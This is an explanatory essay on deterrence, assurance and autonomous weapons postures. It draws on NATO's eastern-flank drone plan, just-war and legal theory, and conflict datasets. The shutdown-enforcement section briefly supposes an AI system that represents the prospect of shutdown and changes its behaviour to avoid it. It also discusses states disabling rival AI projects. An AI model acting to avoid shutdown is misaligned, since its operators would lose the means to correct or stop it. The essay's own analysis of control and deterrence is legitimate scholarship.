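# Deterrence and assurance in military AI and autonomous weapons postures

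## What do deterrence, assurance and a military AI posture mean?

A military posture is the standing arrangement of forces, plans, orders and declarations that shows what an actor is ready to do. Armies now use artificial intelligence in their postures to sort data from thousands of sensors, pick out possible targets, steer drones and, in some weapons, decide when to fire. Governments mostly describe such postures as deterrence, meaning that they hope to prevent an attack by making it look painful or futile. A rival may see the same drones and plans as preparation for an attack on itself. Much of the debate about military AI is about this difference in interpretation, and whether promises, inspections and agreed channels of communication can narrow it. A related debate is about states that might sabotage each other's AI projects, and people who keep the ability to switch AI systems off.

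A current example is the plan for NATO's border with Russia that V Corps, the US Army's forward-deployed corps in Europe, was developing with allies. In February 2026 the Army's own account, *Forging the Eastern Flank Deterrence Line* (Blanco, 2026), described a network of sensors, AI tools for staff officers, rocket artillery and large numbers of cheap unmanned systems that commanders are willing to lose. The corps commander wanted deterrence to rest on "denial, not simply presence". By June, when *U.S. Army air defenders in Europe talk the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative* (Watkins, 2026) reported on the plan, the Army had changed "Line" to "Initiative", and the plan is now usually called EFDI.

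In *Interview with Sam Rosenberg* (Manea, 2026), Lt. Col. Rosenberg, who led the work on the concept, describes a mostly uncrewed zone along the frontier with three layers. In the detection layer, ground sensors and drones would watch for Russian troops. In the disruption layer, one-way attack drones and bomber drones would hit them. In the third, long-range artillery, missiles and longer-range drones would destroy what remains. A shared data network would let one country spot a threat and another fire on it. The planners worry that within about two years of the fighting in Ukraine ending, Russia could mass more troops at the border than NATO keeps there. The machines would wear that force down until NATO's soldiers could manoeuvre against it.

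This example includes every part of a posture. The drones and interceptors are the forces, the three layers are the plan, the rules on who may open fire are the orders, and the generals' public statements are the declarations.

### How a threat deters

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening to punish it (deterrence by punishment) or to make it fail (deterrence by denial). Rosenberg said that NATO relied on punishment before 2022. It kept modest forces near the border as a tripwire, too weak to stop an invasion but certain to draw their home countries into the war. He thinks Ukraine has exposed the flaw in that arrangement, because lost ground is extremely hard to retake and Russia might seize a strip quickly, then use nuclear threats to keep it.

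Denial need not be purely defensive. Rosenberg objected to calling EFDI simply a defensive concept and said its real deterrent value lies in the ability to manoeuvre and to put at risk something Russia values. Brig. Gen. Jamie Murray, deputy commander of the Estonian Division, went further in C4ISRNET's *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around autonomous zone* (2026). He said NATO's logic combines punishment and denial, and that the "kill zone", the strip in which drones and artillery destroy whatever moves, could conceivably lie on Russia's side of the border.

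A threat of either kind must meet three conditions. The side making it must be able to carry it out (capability), the target must believe that it would (credibility), and the target must know which act will bring the harm (communication). Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, adds that the threatener must know what the target values, since the threat's success depends on the target's perception.

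Capability is the weak point of the new drone postures. Rosenberg said that the United States and its allies cannot yet field these systems at scale or affordably. Capability is also the weak point in the Taiwan Strait, where American planners have a related concept called Hellscape, in which swarms of uncrewed boats and aircraft would meet a Chinese invasion fleet. In *Crossing a Hellscape*, a study of Chinese military writing for the US Naval War College, Easton (2026) judged that the Communist Party authorities find the idea disquieting but are probably not convinced that the effort has succeeded. They have some reason for doubt, because the drone budget that Taiwan passed on 14 August 2026 does not specifically fund any lethal military drones, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, August 18, 2026* (2026). The budget pays for industrial development and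 purchases for civilian and other cabinet agencies.

A threat can lack credibility even when the capability behind it is beyond doubt. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose *Arms and Influence* (1966) supplied much of this field's vocabulary, illustrated this with a film scene in which a pirate holds a knife to a captive's throat to learn where the money is. The captive keeps quiet because both men know that a dead man cannot tell the pirate anything. Small provocations are hard to deter for a different reason, which is that each one seems too minor to fight over. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling explained these "salami tactics" through a child who has been told not to go in the water. He dips his feet, then stands, then wades, and no single step seems worth a fight. Drones that stray into Latvia or Poland in peacetime create the same problem for NATO, since the army must decide whether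 to shoot one down and consider where it will land. Murray's nightmare was a Russian leader "nibbling a bit" of a member's territory, betting that the alliance would not react. A denial force has an advantage over the tripwire here, because shooting at intruders as they arrive takes less resolve than starting a larger war over land they already hold.

Armed forces do much of their communication through exercises. The US Indo-Pacific Command held more than 100 joint exercises in 2025. *U.S. Indo-Pacific Command Posture* (Paparo, 2026), its commander's annual statement to Congress, gives one purpose of such activity as making sure adversaries grasp American "capability and will". AI is harder to display than a missile because its military value lies largely in software that armed forces want to keep secret and that outsiders could not easily assess anyway. Lonergan thinks signalling with AI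 will be especially difficult for this reason.

### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence uses a threat to keep things as they are, while compellence uses one to make someone act or stop acting. A threat meant to keep an army from crossing a border is deterrent, and one meant to make it leave land it has taken is compellent. Schelling, who coined the word "compellence", distinguished the two by who has to move first. If I park my car across your road, I can sit still, and you decide whether we collide. To make me move by threatening to ram me, you must drive so fast that you can no longer stop and only I can prevent the crash. A compellent threat therefore often means starting the punishment and continuing it until the other side gives way, so the punishment has to be one that the threatener can also bear for that long.

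Deterrence and compellence can undercut each other. *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* (Pauly, 2025) argues that demanding that North Korea give up its nuclear weapons (compellence) weakens the message that it will be safe if it does not use them (deterrence). Not everyone separates the two concepts as Schelling did. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) reports that Chinese scholars tend to treat compellence as part of deterrence, and that some of them count a limited use of force as a deterrent. Lonergan reports similar work on Russia, where strategists treat deterrence as a continuum that extends through war. An American deployment meant to keep an adversary where it is may therefore look like a demand for a concession to officers whose own doctrine would use the same deployment to make one.

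### Why a threat needs an assurance

"Stop or I shoot" gives a person a reason to stop only if he believes stopping will save him. If he expects to be shot either way, he may as well keep running, or fire first. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling argues that a threat needs "the corresponding assurance, possibly an implicit one" to be effective. An assurance, in this sense, is a believable promise not to carry out the threatened harm if the other side complies.

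Strategists have spent far more effort on making threats believable than on this second half. The political scientist Reid Pauly built a theory of coercion around the neglected part. His doctoral thesis, *Stop or I'll shoot, comply and I won't* (Pauly, 2019), argued that threats often fail because the harm does not depend enough on what the target does. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of his 2025 book *The Art of Coercion*, he sharpened this into what he calls the assurance dilemma, in which the steps that make a threat more severe and more credible also make the promise of restraint harder to believe. Greater strength alone has this effect, because a stronger threatener could more easily hurt a target that has complied.

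Pauly's historical cases suggest that a broken assurance does harm but doesn't always stop states from accepting a later one. Libya agreed to give up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and in 2011 Western states intervened in the war that overthrew Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea cites this as a reason never to disarm. Iran knew what had happened to Libya and still made a nuclear deal in 2015. On Pauly's reading, Iran concluded that another deal was not worth having only after the United States abandoned that one.

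EFDI also implicitly assures Russia that its forces will not be harmed if they stay on their own side of the border. If NATO's drones could reach only a narrow strip of NATO territory, their design would be the main reason to believe this. But the concept began as a way to take down the three complexes of Russian air defences and missiles that could keep NATO reinforcements out, and those who run it want forces that can manoeuvre. Moscow therefore has to trust NATO not to use such forces unless Russia invades. NATO likewise has to judge Moscow's stated intentions. RBC's *НАТО планирует запуск антидроновой системы у границ России в 2027 году* (2026) repeats Moscow's denial that it plans to attack the alliance, but NATO's planners still prepare for an attack.

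Reassurance, which is easily confused with assurance, is action meant to show a rival that one has no aggressive aims, whether or not anyone has made a threat. Pauly summarizes it as "I mean you no harm", and an assurance as the conditional "if you comply, I will not harm you". Someone giving an assurance wants the target to keep fearing the threat, while someone offering reassurance wants the target to be less afraid. But usage varies. Lonergan uses "reassurance" for the conditional promise, and diplomats use it for promises to defend an ally.

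Reassurance is the usual remedy for the security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other less safe. Words alone rarely reassure, so governments look for a costly signal, an act that shows intent because an actor with other intentions would not accept the losses it brings. Pauly's examples include cancelling or moving a joint exercise, which means an immediate loss of money or political standing, and making a public promise that would embarrass the leader who broke it.

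### Autonomous weapons and human control

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. "Unmanned" means only that nobody is aboard. Most of the drones in the news from Ukraine are unmanned, but pilots fly many of them remotely, using a screen. NATO officers blur this distinction when they talk of an "autonomous zone", because they are describing a strip of land where only unmanned systems operate.

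Specialists classify weapons by the human's role in the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person has approved the target. With a human on the loop, it chooses and attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is active, or nobody is watching to do so. Sacks imagines a naval blockade that the defender has switched permanently to autonomous mode, with instructions to engage any foreign vessel that comes within a set distance. If the defender keeps no override, humans are out of the loop once that mode is on.

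Under EFDI, human operators will have the final say on each strike along some 3,500 kilometres of border, according to TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders*. They will not fly the drones because, as the officer in charge of the data network put it, "we don't have a million pilots". However, Brig. Gen. Chris Gent of NATO's land command told C4ISRNET that member states still differ over whether autonomous sensors may fire weapons, and that the aim is for sensors to trigger weapons across national borders. Human approval also becomes a weaker check as the number of requests rises, because an operator with only seconds for each may end up confirming whatever the software proposes.

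Fully autonomous weapons have existed for decades. Warships have carried the American Phalanx gun since 1980, and in its automatic mode it finds, tracks and fires on incoming missiles. As of late 2026, cheap drones can handle more of an attack than before. Lonergan notes that drones have already shown they can evade countermeasures and close in on targets by themselves, and TechRadar has reported battlefield tests in Ukraine's Kharkiv region of aircraft that autonomously hunt Russian Shahed attack drones. In these examples, full autonomy is used mostly to defend against other machines.

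The large standing force that EFDI's planners describe does not exist yet. NATO ran a technical trial in Finland (NATO Allied Command Transformation, *Forging Strength through Unity*, 2025), and American MEROPS interceptor drones have gone to Poland and Romania. Latvia announced in May that it was sending teams with interceptors to the Russian border (Ruitenberg, *Latvia sends mobile intercept units to Russian border*, 2026). The first counter-drone capability under EFDI is due only in 2027 (Adamowski, *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year*, 2026), with eight countries in the first group (Teige, *NATO Sets 2027 Goal for Eastern Flank Drone Defense*, 2026). For now the posture consists more of plans and declarations than of forces, but the Chinese reaction to Hellscape suggests that this is enough to worry a rival.

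### Shutdown enforcement, verification and confidence-building

Shutdown enforcement is readiness to stop an AI system by force or technical means. The term covers two very different situations. In one, a state prepares to disable a rival's AI project, for instance by hacking the computers that train a model, cutting their power or bombing the data centre. The threat is aimed at people in a government or company, who can weigh it and back down. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a deterrence regime based on such threats, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). By Schelling's test, a threat meant to keep a project from starting is deterrence, while a demand to halt one already under way is compellence, which is harder. Lonergan argues that it is also hard for a state to communicate a clear threat against a future capability it cannot yet define.

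In the other situation, people keep the means to stop an AI system itself. An operator might end its processes, withdraw its access to other computers or cut its power, without any rival state being involved. A working switch stops the system whether or not the system has information about the switch, so this may be control rather than a threat. The terms "deterrence" and "assurance" begin to apply if the system can represent the prospect of shutdown and change its behaviour to avoid it.

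Verification is checking whether a party keeps a commitment, either by agreed means, such as inspectors whom both sides admit, or by national means, such as a country's own satellites.

A confidence-building measure is a step, such as notification, a hotline or a code of conduct, that helps states avoid misreading each other without necessarily limiting arms. For Korea, Pauly suggests advance notice of missile tests, which would leave both arsenals unchanged but spare each side from guessing what a launch means.

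## Does readiness to use force count as conflict if nobody is attacked?

Suppose that NATO finishes its drone zone along the Russian border and Russia never tests it. Thousands of armed machines stay there for years, the Russian army watches them, and nobody fires. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), would have called this war, though most people would call it a tense peace. The word can matter in practice, because a government that thinks it is already at war may also think it is free to strike first.

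### War without battle

Hobbes defined war as a stretch of time in which the will to fight is "sufficiently known", so it "consisteth not in battle only". He compared it to foul weather, which is an inclination to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. War likewise lasts as long as the parties show a disposition to fight and there is "no assurance to the contrary", and he counted all other time as peace.

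Weapons matter here only as evidence of what people expect, since this definition does not mention them. A man who arms himself for a journey, locks his doors at night and locks his chests against his own servants shows that he distrusts other people, whatever he says about them. Kings show the same distrust through their "forts, garrisons, and guns upon the frontiers" and their spies in neighbouring countries, which amount to "a posture of war". NATO's plan replaces some of the garrisons with drones and some of the spies with ground sensors, but it still fits that description.

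Hobbes thought that promises bind people only through fear of what will happen if they break them. A sovereign can make his subjects afraid to break their word, but states have no sovereign over them. On a strict reading, then, every state is always at war with every other, and no assurance, such as a treaty or hotline, can change this. A looser reading, on which states are at war only when they are known to be willing to fight, better fits his comparison of war to weather. On that reading, Norway and Sweden are at peace because nobody believes that either wants to fight the other. However, Hobbes's remark that kings are in a posture of war "in all times" favours the strict reading.

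In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant wanted states to abolish standing armies in time because they "incessantly menace other states by their readiness". He argued that one state's army leads its neighbours to enlarge theirs, with no natural limit, until staying armed costs more than a short war and a government attacks to end the expense. He added that paying men to kill or be killed uses them as machines in someone else's hands.

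Autonomous weapons change the balance of these arguments. They still pose a threat, which may grow because drones do not sleep or go on leave. But when drones stand ready in place of soldiers, no soldier is used as a machine. If the weapons are as cheap as NATO's planners hope, a government will also have less reason to start a war to save money, though it will have less reason to stop building them.

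Kant exempted citizens who train from time to time to defend their country. He did not fully explain why, but a plausible reason is that a militia has to assemble before it can attack, so its neighbours get some warning. Drones that sit charged and loaded near a launch site give much less warning, even if their owner would use them only in defence.

Kant's more basic complaint was about the lack of law between neighbours. He thought their natural condition was one of war, meaning "at least an unceasing threat of war" even when there is no open fighting. Even if my neighbour has not attacked me, I may treat him as an enemy unless he gives me security under a law that binds us both. In a footnote Kant went further and argued that such a neighbour injures me merely by living outside the law, because his condition constantly threatens me, and that I may make him either join me under a law or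 move away. Disarmament alone would not end this injury, since he would still be outside the law. Kant did not give states the same right to compel each other, because each already has a lawful constitution at home. He wanted them to form a league by agreement.

John Locke defined war more narrowly in *Of the State of War*, a chapter of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He held that war begins when someone declares, by word or action, a "sedate, settled design" on another's life. An angry outburst doesn't count. Neither does the mere absence of a ruler, since people without a common judge can live together in peace and help each other. Locke complained that "some men have confounded" the state of nature with the state of war, a remark that readers usually take as aimed at Hobbes. For Locke, war requires force without right, or a declared design to use it.

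Locke also thought a state of war could exist without a battle. Once an aggressor's design is plain, the person it threatens may kill him as he might kill a wolf. A victim may kill a thief who has not yet hurt him, because he has no reason to think that a man who uses force to get him into his power will stop at taking his money. By the same reasoning, anyone who tries to get another person into his "absolute power" has put himself in a state of war with that person. A government could use this argument to claim that a rival seeking overwhelming superiority in AI has already begun a war. Locke's text offers little protection against such a self-serving claim, because he wrote that where there is no judge on earth, each party decides in his own conscience whether the other has made war on him.

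*Violence, Peace, and Peace Research*, by the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung (1969), is the usual source for the idea that peace means more than the absence of war. Galtung defined negative peace as the absence of personal violence, which somebody commits. Positive peace is the absence of structural violence, which is avoidable harm caused by the way a society works, as when people starve although there is enough food. Because positive peace means social justice rather than freedom from threats, a border lined with idle drones is mainly a problem for negative peace.

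Galtung had two ideas about such a border. A nation that displays its weapons, for instance by testing nuclear arms, may hurt nobody, but the display is a threat. He thought one might even call it psychological violence because it constrains what other people can do, and he pointed out that the balance of power depends on this effect. His second idea was latent violence, which has not happened but "might easily come about" because the situation is so unstable that a small challenge would set off a great deal of killing. He wanted a term for the day, the hour and the second before the first shot. Latent violence can vary in degree, which Hobbes's definition does not allow. For example, two drone forces of the same size differ in latent violence if one would open fire on a stray aircraft and the other would need a week of orders before firing.

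### What the law requires

Lawyers mostly speak of "armed conflict" instead of war, and they say it begins with the use of force. The standard definition comes from the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb whom the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried for crimes in the Prijedor region. In 1995 he argued on appeal that the tribunal had no jurisdiction, partly because there had been no armed combat there, although he conceded that tanks had moved through the region. The judges replied that an armed conflict exists "whenever there is a resort to armed force between States", or when there is protracted violence involving organised armed groups. The passage heads much of the later case law on *Armed conflict*, a page kept by the IRMCT, the tribunal's successor court.

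Between states, the tribunal's test requires no minimum number of deaths or days of fighting, but a threat, a plan or an alert does not meet it, however alarming. Once a conflict has begun, the laws of war apply until "a general conclusion of peace", and they apply across the whole territory of the warring states, including places where nobody is fighting. This is similar to Hobbes's comparison of war to weather, in which the quiet days between battles are still part of the war. Unlike Hobbes, though, the tribunal requires that somebody has first used force.

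A posture can fall short of armed conflict and still be illegal. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, and it applies in peacetime. It is hard to say when readiness becomes a threat. The International Court of Justice (1996) addressed this question in an advisory opinion, after the UN General Assembly asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

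In paragraph 47 of the opinion, the Court said that declaring readiness to use force is lawful only if using that force would be lawful. A state may not threaten another in order to take its territory, or to make it "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths". Readiness to repel an invasion can be lawful, because the Charter recognises a right of self-defence against armed attack, provided that the force is necessary and proportionate. NATO's threat to destroy troops who cross the border therefore looks lawful, but threatening to use the same drones unless Russia changed its government would be illegal.

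The Court said that a threat to use force is unlawful if using that force would be unlawful, but it did not say that every threat of lawful force is lawful. A state that announced its right of self-defence every week while massing drones on a neighbour's border might still face the argument that it was making an unlawful threat.

Some governments told the International Court of Justice that merely possessing nuclear weapons is an unlawful threat. The Court accepted part of their reasoning in paragraph 48 of its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. It agreed that possession may justify an inference of readiness to use the weapons, and that deterrence works only if the intention to use them is credible. But it did not conclude that possession is itself an unlawful threat. That depends on whether the particular use the owner has in mind would attack another state's territory or independence,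 or would "necessarily violate" necessity and proportionality even in defence. The same reasoning would apply to a stockpile of autonomous weapons. The judges split seven to seven on the use of nuclear weapons, and the President's casting vote decided the matter. The Court held that using them would generally breach the laws of war, but it could not say definitively whether this would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake.

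### A threat that one hopes never to carry out

The Court's rule has a counterpart in ethics, the principle that it is wrong to intend a wrong act. The philosopher Gregory Kavka called this the Wrongful Intentions Principle and argued in "Some Paradoxes of Deterrence" (1978) that it fails for some deterrent threats.

Kavka considered a leader who can prevent a devastating attack only by intending to retaliate. Carrying out the retaliation would be wrong, because it would kill a great many innocent people and achieve nothing once deterrence had failed. But if the enemy detects the intention, he will probably not attack, and then nobody dies on either side. We normally condemn an intention to do harm because it leads to the harm, but a deterrent intention is meant to prevent the attack that would trigger retaliation. Kavka concluded that if the attack is terrible and likely, and the threat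 is likely to prevent it, forming the intention can be right even though acting on it would be wrong.

Kavka also saw that a decent and rational leader might be unable to form the intention to retaliate. His later "toxin puzzle" (1983) shows why. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. The money arrives in the morning, before you would have to drink. You know that by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink, so you cannot sincerely intend to. A leader who knows that retaliation would be pointless and wrong has the same difficulty. Kavka thought that she might have to make herself a worse person or hand the decision to someone who would go through with it. She could also hand it to a machine. But switching on a machine that will kill innocent people under certain conditions is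 harder to excuse than an intention, because it is already an act and exposes those people to a real risk of error.

John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez rejected Kavka's conclusion in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). They argued that a conditional intention is still an intention, and that someone resolved to kill innocent people if provoked already intends murder. The theologian Paul Ramsey had earlier imagined a town that stops reckless driving by tying babies to the front bumpers of cars. The roads become safe and no baby is hurt, but hardly anyone thinks this would make it right. Ramsey's example is a strong reply to anyone who judges threats only by their results. Kavka's argument also depends on how likely the attack is and how well the threat would work, and nobody has reliable figures for either.

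This paradox arises only when carrying out the threat would be wrong. An officer who intends to destroy tanks if they cross into Estonia intends nothing wrong, so he doesn't need Kavka's argument to excuse him. He would need it if his weapons could not distinguish soldiers from villagers, or if he planned to respond by attacking a city.

A threat can also be hostile without being wrong. A householder who tells an armed burglar that she will shoot is hostile to him, though most people would say she is within her rights. Her threat works by making the burglar fear her. It is hostile even if she hopes not to fire, just as a mugger's threat is hostile even if he hopes his victim will simply hand over the wallet. So when a state says "We hope never to use it," a rival learns very little about whether its posture is hostile.

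### How researchers count conflicts

Political scientists who study hundreds of disputes need rules that coders can apply without guessing what anyone intended. Two widely used datasets have nearly opposite rules.

The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* covers 1816 to 2014. It counts cases of "the threat, display or use of military force short of war" that one state explicitly directs at another's government, officials, forces, property or territory, even if nobody is hurt. Gibler and Miller (2023) rebuilt these data after a long quarrel with the project over what they describe as thousands of errors in the original, and they present their version in *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook*.

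In the companion to that codebook, Gibler and Miller (2023), in *The Militarized Interstate Events (MIE) Codebook, 1816-2014*, give each type of action a hostility level from 1 to 5:

- Level 1 is no militarised action.
- Level 2 is a threat, for example to use force, to blockade or to occupy territory.
- Level 3 is a display of force. It includes a show of force, an alert, a nuclear alert, a mobilisation, the fortifying of a border and a border violation.
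- Level 4 is a use of force, such as a blockade, a seizure or an attack.
- Level 5 is war.

An order to put forces on alert therefore ranks above a spoken threat to use them, but Gibler and Miller warn against reading the levels as a scale of danger. Their data include armed clashes over goats and mules that had wandered across a border, whereas the threats and blockade of the Cuban Missile Crisis could have led to a world war.

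Their list includes "alert" but does not define it. *Exhibit Military Posture*, Parus Analytics' guide to CAMEO, a scheme for turning news reports into data, is more exact. Coders should record an increase in alert status when there are formal military orders to go on alert, and should name the party the move is directed against as the target.

An autonomous force is hard to place in these categories. If a commander puts drones facing a particular neighbour on alert, the event belongs at level 3. But if the drones are always armed and watching, he has no such order to give, so there may be nothing to code, even though the force could fire sooner. A news report might still bring it into the data, since the CAMEO guide's own example is of troops who "remained on alert". But event data mostly record changes, and a posture that never relaxes produces few. A state's involvement can also lapse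 in the data if nothing new happens. Gibler and Miller treat Syria as having left a long confrontation between Lebanon and Israel several times, because more than once six months passed between militarised events. NATO's drone zone might therefore enter such data once, as a fortified border, and then drop out while the machines were still there.

Researchers at Uppsala University use a much narrower definition. Under the *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026), a conflict must be over government or territory, and at least one party must be the government of a state. The parties must use armed force against each other, defined as "use of arms, resulting in deaths", and at least 25 people must die in battle within a calendar year. A conflict with a thousand deaths in a year is classed as a war. "Arms" can mean anything material, including sticks, stones and water, so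 autonomous weapons qualify. An alert does not count as conflict at any level of readiness, because it causes no deaths.

The rule is a little arbitrary because it counts deaths by calendar year. Thirty deaths between June and September put a conflict on the list, but thirty deaths between November and February may not, if neither year reaches 25. Autonomous weapons raise a more serious problem. If China and Taiwan spent a summer sinking each other's drone boats in the Taiwan Strait without killing anyone, a coder following Gibler and Miller would record a series of attacks at level 4, and a lawyer applying the Tadić definition would probably find an armed conflict. The Uppsala data would not include it. As machines do more of the fighting, counts of battle deaths will become a poorer guide to how much states are fighting.

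For now, though, the Uppsala rule gives a usable picture of deadly violence. Rustad (2026) uses Uppsala data in *Conflict trends* to count 65 active conflicts in 35 countries in 2025, the most since 1946. The number of international conflicts rose from four to eight.

### Three postures compared

Three imaginary cases show how much these tests differ. In the first, a country keeps autonomous drones in a depot on its own territory, names no target and makes no demand. In the second, it sends an armed autonomous patrol to the edge of a rival's waters and announces that the patrol will attack unless the rival leaves a disputed island by Friday. In the third, it has a standing plan to disable a rival's data centre if the rival trains an AI model above a certain size.

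| Test | Drones in a depot | Patrol with an ultimatum | Plan against a data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbes: a known will to fight, without assurance | War on the strict reading; on the looser one, only if others know of a will to fight | War | War once the rival learns of the plan |
| Kant: readiness, and no shared law | A menace, especially if the drones can launch at once | A menace | A menace, even if secret |
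| Locke: a declared, settled design of force without right | No | Yes, unless the country has a right to use force over the island | Yes if declared, unless the rival's own bid for power came first |
| Galtung: personal violence, displayed or latent | Latent violence if relations are unstable | A threat, and perhaps psychological violence | Latent violence; a threat once announced |
| Tadić: resort to armed force | No | Not until the patrol uses force | Not until someone carries it out, and perhaps not then |
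| International Court of Justice: would the force be lawful? | No unlawful threat without an unlawful use in view | Unlawful unless the attack would be self-defence | If announced, hard to defend as lawful |
| Gibler and Miller: threat, display or use of force against a state | No event | Level 2 for the ultimatum, level 3 for the patrol | Level 2 if the government openly threatens military force |
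| Pettersson: 25 battle deaths in a year | No | No | No |
| Kavka: would carrying out the threat be wrong? | No threat to judge | Depends on the claim to the island and on who would die | The paradox arises if the attack would wrongly harm bystanders |

Most of the difficult entries concern the data centre. Training a model is not an armed attack, so a state that threatened to stop it by force would struggle to claim self-defence, and its demand might look like an attempt to make the rival change its economic course. But the state may plan to corrupt some files or shut down some servers without physical damage, and lawyers disagree about whether that is "force". If it is not, Article 2(4) does not cover the threat, although the threat may break other rules, such as the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. The same doubt makes it unclear whether the attack, once carried out, would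 meet the Tadić test for armed conflict.

Galtung argued that destroying property can be psychological violence, either because it may warn people that they are next or because it destroys something dear to its owners. An attack on a data centre could do both. The Uppsala definition of armed conflict might exclude even a deadly attack, since a dispute over who may build powerful AI is not obviously about territory or who governs a state.

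Secrecy also affects whether readiness counts as conflict. Hobbes requires a known disposition to fight, Locke requires a declared design, and the Court was considering intentions that states signal to each other. A secret plan meets none of these conditions, so it can seem less hostile than an announced one. But a secret plan cannot deter anybody, so a rival who discovers one may reasonably suspect it has another purpose.

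### Which disagreements are only about words?

The dispute between Hobbes and the Uppsala researchers is verbal, because if they stopped using the word "war", they could agree on every fact about the drones in the depot. Hobbes knew that garrisons can sit for years without killing anyone, and the Uppsala researchers know that states arm against each other. They use the word for different purposes. Hobbes wanted a name for the insecurity in which people live without a common power, while the Uppsala researchers want a quantity they can compare across countries and decades.

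Hobbes and Locke disagree about whether parties with no ruler above them can trust one another, which is a question about how people and states behave. On a strict reading of Hobbes, inspections and promises between governments are mostly for show. If Locke is right, two states can have a real peace without a world government, and it makes sense to ask which assurances produce it. The record supports Locke at least in part, since Norway and Sweden have been neighbours for generations without a common sovereign, and neither expects the other to attack.

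Kant's view of injury also differs from the Charter's. Kant thought that a neighbour who shares no law with me wrongs me before he does anything. Under the Charter, the right of self-defence depends on an armed attack, so a neighbour who arms himself within the law has done me no wrong that I may answer with force. Kant did not conclude that states may invade their neighbours to bring them under law, but a less patient person who accepts his premise could easily do so, and autonomous weapons that can launch within minutes would strengthen the case for not waiting.

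Kavka and the Court disagree about whether a threat is wrong whenever the threatened act is wrong. Kavka may be right about some cases, but the Court's rule makes better law. His exception applies only when a threat is very likely to work and the danger is very great, and almost any government would decide that its own threats met those conditions.

### Does the wide view turn peace into war?

The obvious objection to Hobbes is that his definition of war leaves hardly any peace. On a strict reading, all 18,528 pairs of states among the United Nations' 193 members are at war, whereas Rustad counted eight international conflicts for 2025. A definition that covers Belgium and Luxembourg as well as Russia and Ukraine is of no use to a defence minister. Hobbes noticed part of this difficulty and wrote that the armed posture of kings does not bring the misery of a war between individuals, because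 kings protect the industry of their subjects. But this reply concedes most of the objection. People dread war mainly because of the misery, so if an armed peace can spare them that, they need a word other than "war" for it.

The wide view also gives aggressors an excuse. If war is already under way whenever a neighbour is armed and gives no assurance, then the state that fires first has not started it. Locke's test of a declared design and the Charter's test of an armed attack at least give outsiders something to look for when they ask who began a war.

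Yet a rule that counts a conflict only once force is used or people die can miss the most dangerous days. Gibler and Miller cite the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example, classing it as a confrontation without fatalities. One American pilot did die when a Soviet missile shot down his U-2 over Cuba, but one death is far below the threshold of 25. Autonomous forces could make such days harder to notice, because they may need fewer human orders to go from waiting to firing.

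It is clearer to reserve "armed conflict" for the use of force and treat a posture's hostility as a matter of degree, as Galtung's idea of latent violence allows. A posture is more hostile when it targets a particular state, comes with a demand for change, or allows a strike with little warning. It is more hostile still when the target has no good reason to believe that complying will keep it safe. The drones in the depot may meet none of these conditions and still frighten a neighbour, who can see how many there are but not what they are for.

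## When does arming for defence make a rival more hostile?

If a state's drones frighten its neighbour, the neighbour will probably build drones too, and the first state will then face a new threat even if it only wanted to protect itself. Robert Jervis (1978) gave the standard account of this security dilemma in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*.

Jervis pointed out that people who fear burglars can bar their windows or move to a safer district, and only criminals have reason to mind. States seldom have such harmless options. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy large enough for that could also raid a rival's coast and cut off its colonies. Before the First World War, the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let Germany conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to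 Berlin. Jervis agreed that Germany built its fleet against Britain, but he noted that Britain could already seize German trade and colonies in any quarrel, and that the Germans knew it.

Good intentions do not remove the problem, partly because no government can bind its successors. A country that trusts its neighbour's present leaders still has to consider who might replace them.

### The spiral model and the deterrence model

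In an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis set out two accounts of how conflicts grow. In the spiral model, both sides want only security. Each arms out of fear, takes the other's arms as proof of aggression and arms further, so threats make things worse and concessions can help. In the deterrence model, one side is an aggressor looking for weakness, so threats keep the peace and concessions convince it that nobody will fight. Even rational states can end up in a spiral. Charles Glaser wrote in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) that the security dilemma gives the spiral model its "rational foundation".

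A spiral is more likely when leaders cannot imagine how they look to others. When the US Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation which thought the treaty was directed against it should remember that the guilty flee when no man pursues. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. By this reasoning, a Soviet objection was evidence of Soviet aggression, so Moscow had no way to express an honest fear. A NATO officer who thinks the planned drone zone is plainly defensive could make the same mistake about Russian complaints, although NATO suspects Russia mainly because it invaded Ukraine.

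The 1930s are the usual example of the deterrence model. Many British leaders believed that better diplomacy could have prevented the First World War, so they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Jervis judged that their policy would have suited a Germany content with its borders, but instead "helped destroy Europe". In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) describe a related danger they call Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to go away. A concession strengthens the side that receives it, so it may only bring a bigger threat.

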